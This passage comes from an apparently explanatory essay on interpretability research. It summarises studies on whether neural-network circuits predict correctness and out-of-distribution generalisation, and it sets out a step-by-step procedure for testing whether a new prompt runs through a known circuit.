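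On single problems, the model almost always got the answer wrong when loading on the numeric circuit was low, and was more likely to be right when loading was high, though the outcome was still uncertain. Someone who wants assurance about a new input has to rely on high loading, which is the weaker predictor. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty in the model's output explained about as much of the variation in correctness as loading did in English, and more than loading did in Spanish and Italian. Circuits found on problems that the models couldn't solve had no predictive value for other formats.

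Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, study image classifiers instead of language models. OOD, or "out of distribution", means data of a different kind from the training data. They find a circuit for each class of object in each style of picture, such as photographs and sketches. If Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in another, the circuit alignment score is

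CAS = average of Sᵢᵢ − average of Sᵢⱼ for i ≠ j

The score is high if the circuit for dogs stays much the same across styles and differs from the circuit for guitars. If all the similarities are 0.9, the score is 0. Subtracting the second average requires the circuit to be specific as well as consistent, which a plain overlap index doesn't do.

The experiment used 48 classifiers with different architectures and training methods, all trained on PACS, a dataset with seven classes in four styles. The classifiers' ranking by CAS had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on a style left out of training. The correlation was 0.58 for the best-known measure based on activations. The result for CAS also depended on how graph similarity between circuits was measured, with a correlation of about 0.89 for one measure and 0.75 for another.

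Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ranking by CAS becomes stable as the number of sampled styles grows. To link this ranking to accuracy, they assume that a classifier with better accuracy on new styles has a higher CAS, which they support with experiments rather than a proof. They also state that a high score isn't evidence that any individual prediction is correct. Someone can use the score to help choose between 48 classifiers, but not to show that one of them has recognised a particular dog for the usual reasons.

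### A procedure for one new input

Much of the uncertainty comes from choices that an analyst can at least make openly. For a reference circuit and one new prompt, the following steps would test the claim:

1. Choose the reading and fix the settings before looking at the new prompt. Write down the graph, the search method, the replacement value and its reference set, the metric, the cut-off and the score that will count as a pass. Otherwise it is too easy to find a cut-off that gives the preferred answer.
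2. Measure the ordinary variation. Repeat the search on fresh prompts of the tested kind; Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8 as a standard for stability. Then put several hundred held-out prompts of the tested kind through exactly the same test as the new one. If only 2 of 400 score lower than the new prompt, it is unusual, even if its score sounds high.
3. Try prompts that ought to fail. Include unrelated tasks, and prompts with similar wording that don't require the behaviour. If these pass as easily as the new prompt, a pass means little.
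4. Test reliance as well as sufficiency. Run the reference circuit alone on the new prompt, then remove it from the full model. Compare the damage with that from removing another task's circuit and a random set with the same mix of components. If the answer survives the removal, check for backups before concluding that the model doesn't use the circuit.
5. Test transfer and signals. Write close variants of the new prompt, find a circuit on them, and run it and the reference circuit on each other's prompts. Then swap activations at the important components between the new prompt and tested ones. Some of the swaps should change the answer and others should leave it alone, and the analyst should predict which in advance.
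6. Vary the settings one at a time, including the replacement value, the metric, the cut-off, the search method and the size of the units. A changed verdict isn't always an error, since zeros and means delete different information, but the analyst should be able to say what information explains the change.
7. State the claim together with the settings.

A hypothetical report on an IOI prompt might say that the 26 heads recover 90% of the logit difference after replacing the other heads' outputs with their means over three-name prompts, which is normal for held-out prompts. It might add that the 26 heads recover only 55% after replacing those outputs with zeros, and that head (9,9) receives the signals typical of prompts where the answer comes second. This is longer than "it runs through the same circuit", but a reader can check it and see which predictions it supports.

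The procedure still depends on the held-out prompts in step 2. If someone has tampered with the sensors in a way unlike any of the tested cases, a normal score shows only that this test didn't detect the difference. A single prompt also gives a less precise measurement than a dataset, and the variants in step 5 help only if the model processes them the same way as the original.

Nobody knows how well any of this would work on the strongest current models, because the studies used much smaller ones. Makou and colleagues tested models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, Li and Subramani up to 4 billion, Rai and colleagues up to 8 billion, and Sun up to 9 billion. Franco and colleagues used GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B for their main IOI experiments. De Varda and colleagues went up to 32 billion parameters, but their task was adding and subtracting two or three numbers. Li and Subramani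 suggest that a larger model might have enough capacity for circuits that are both consistent across prompts and distinct between tasks, which would make claims about new inputs easier to test.
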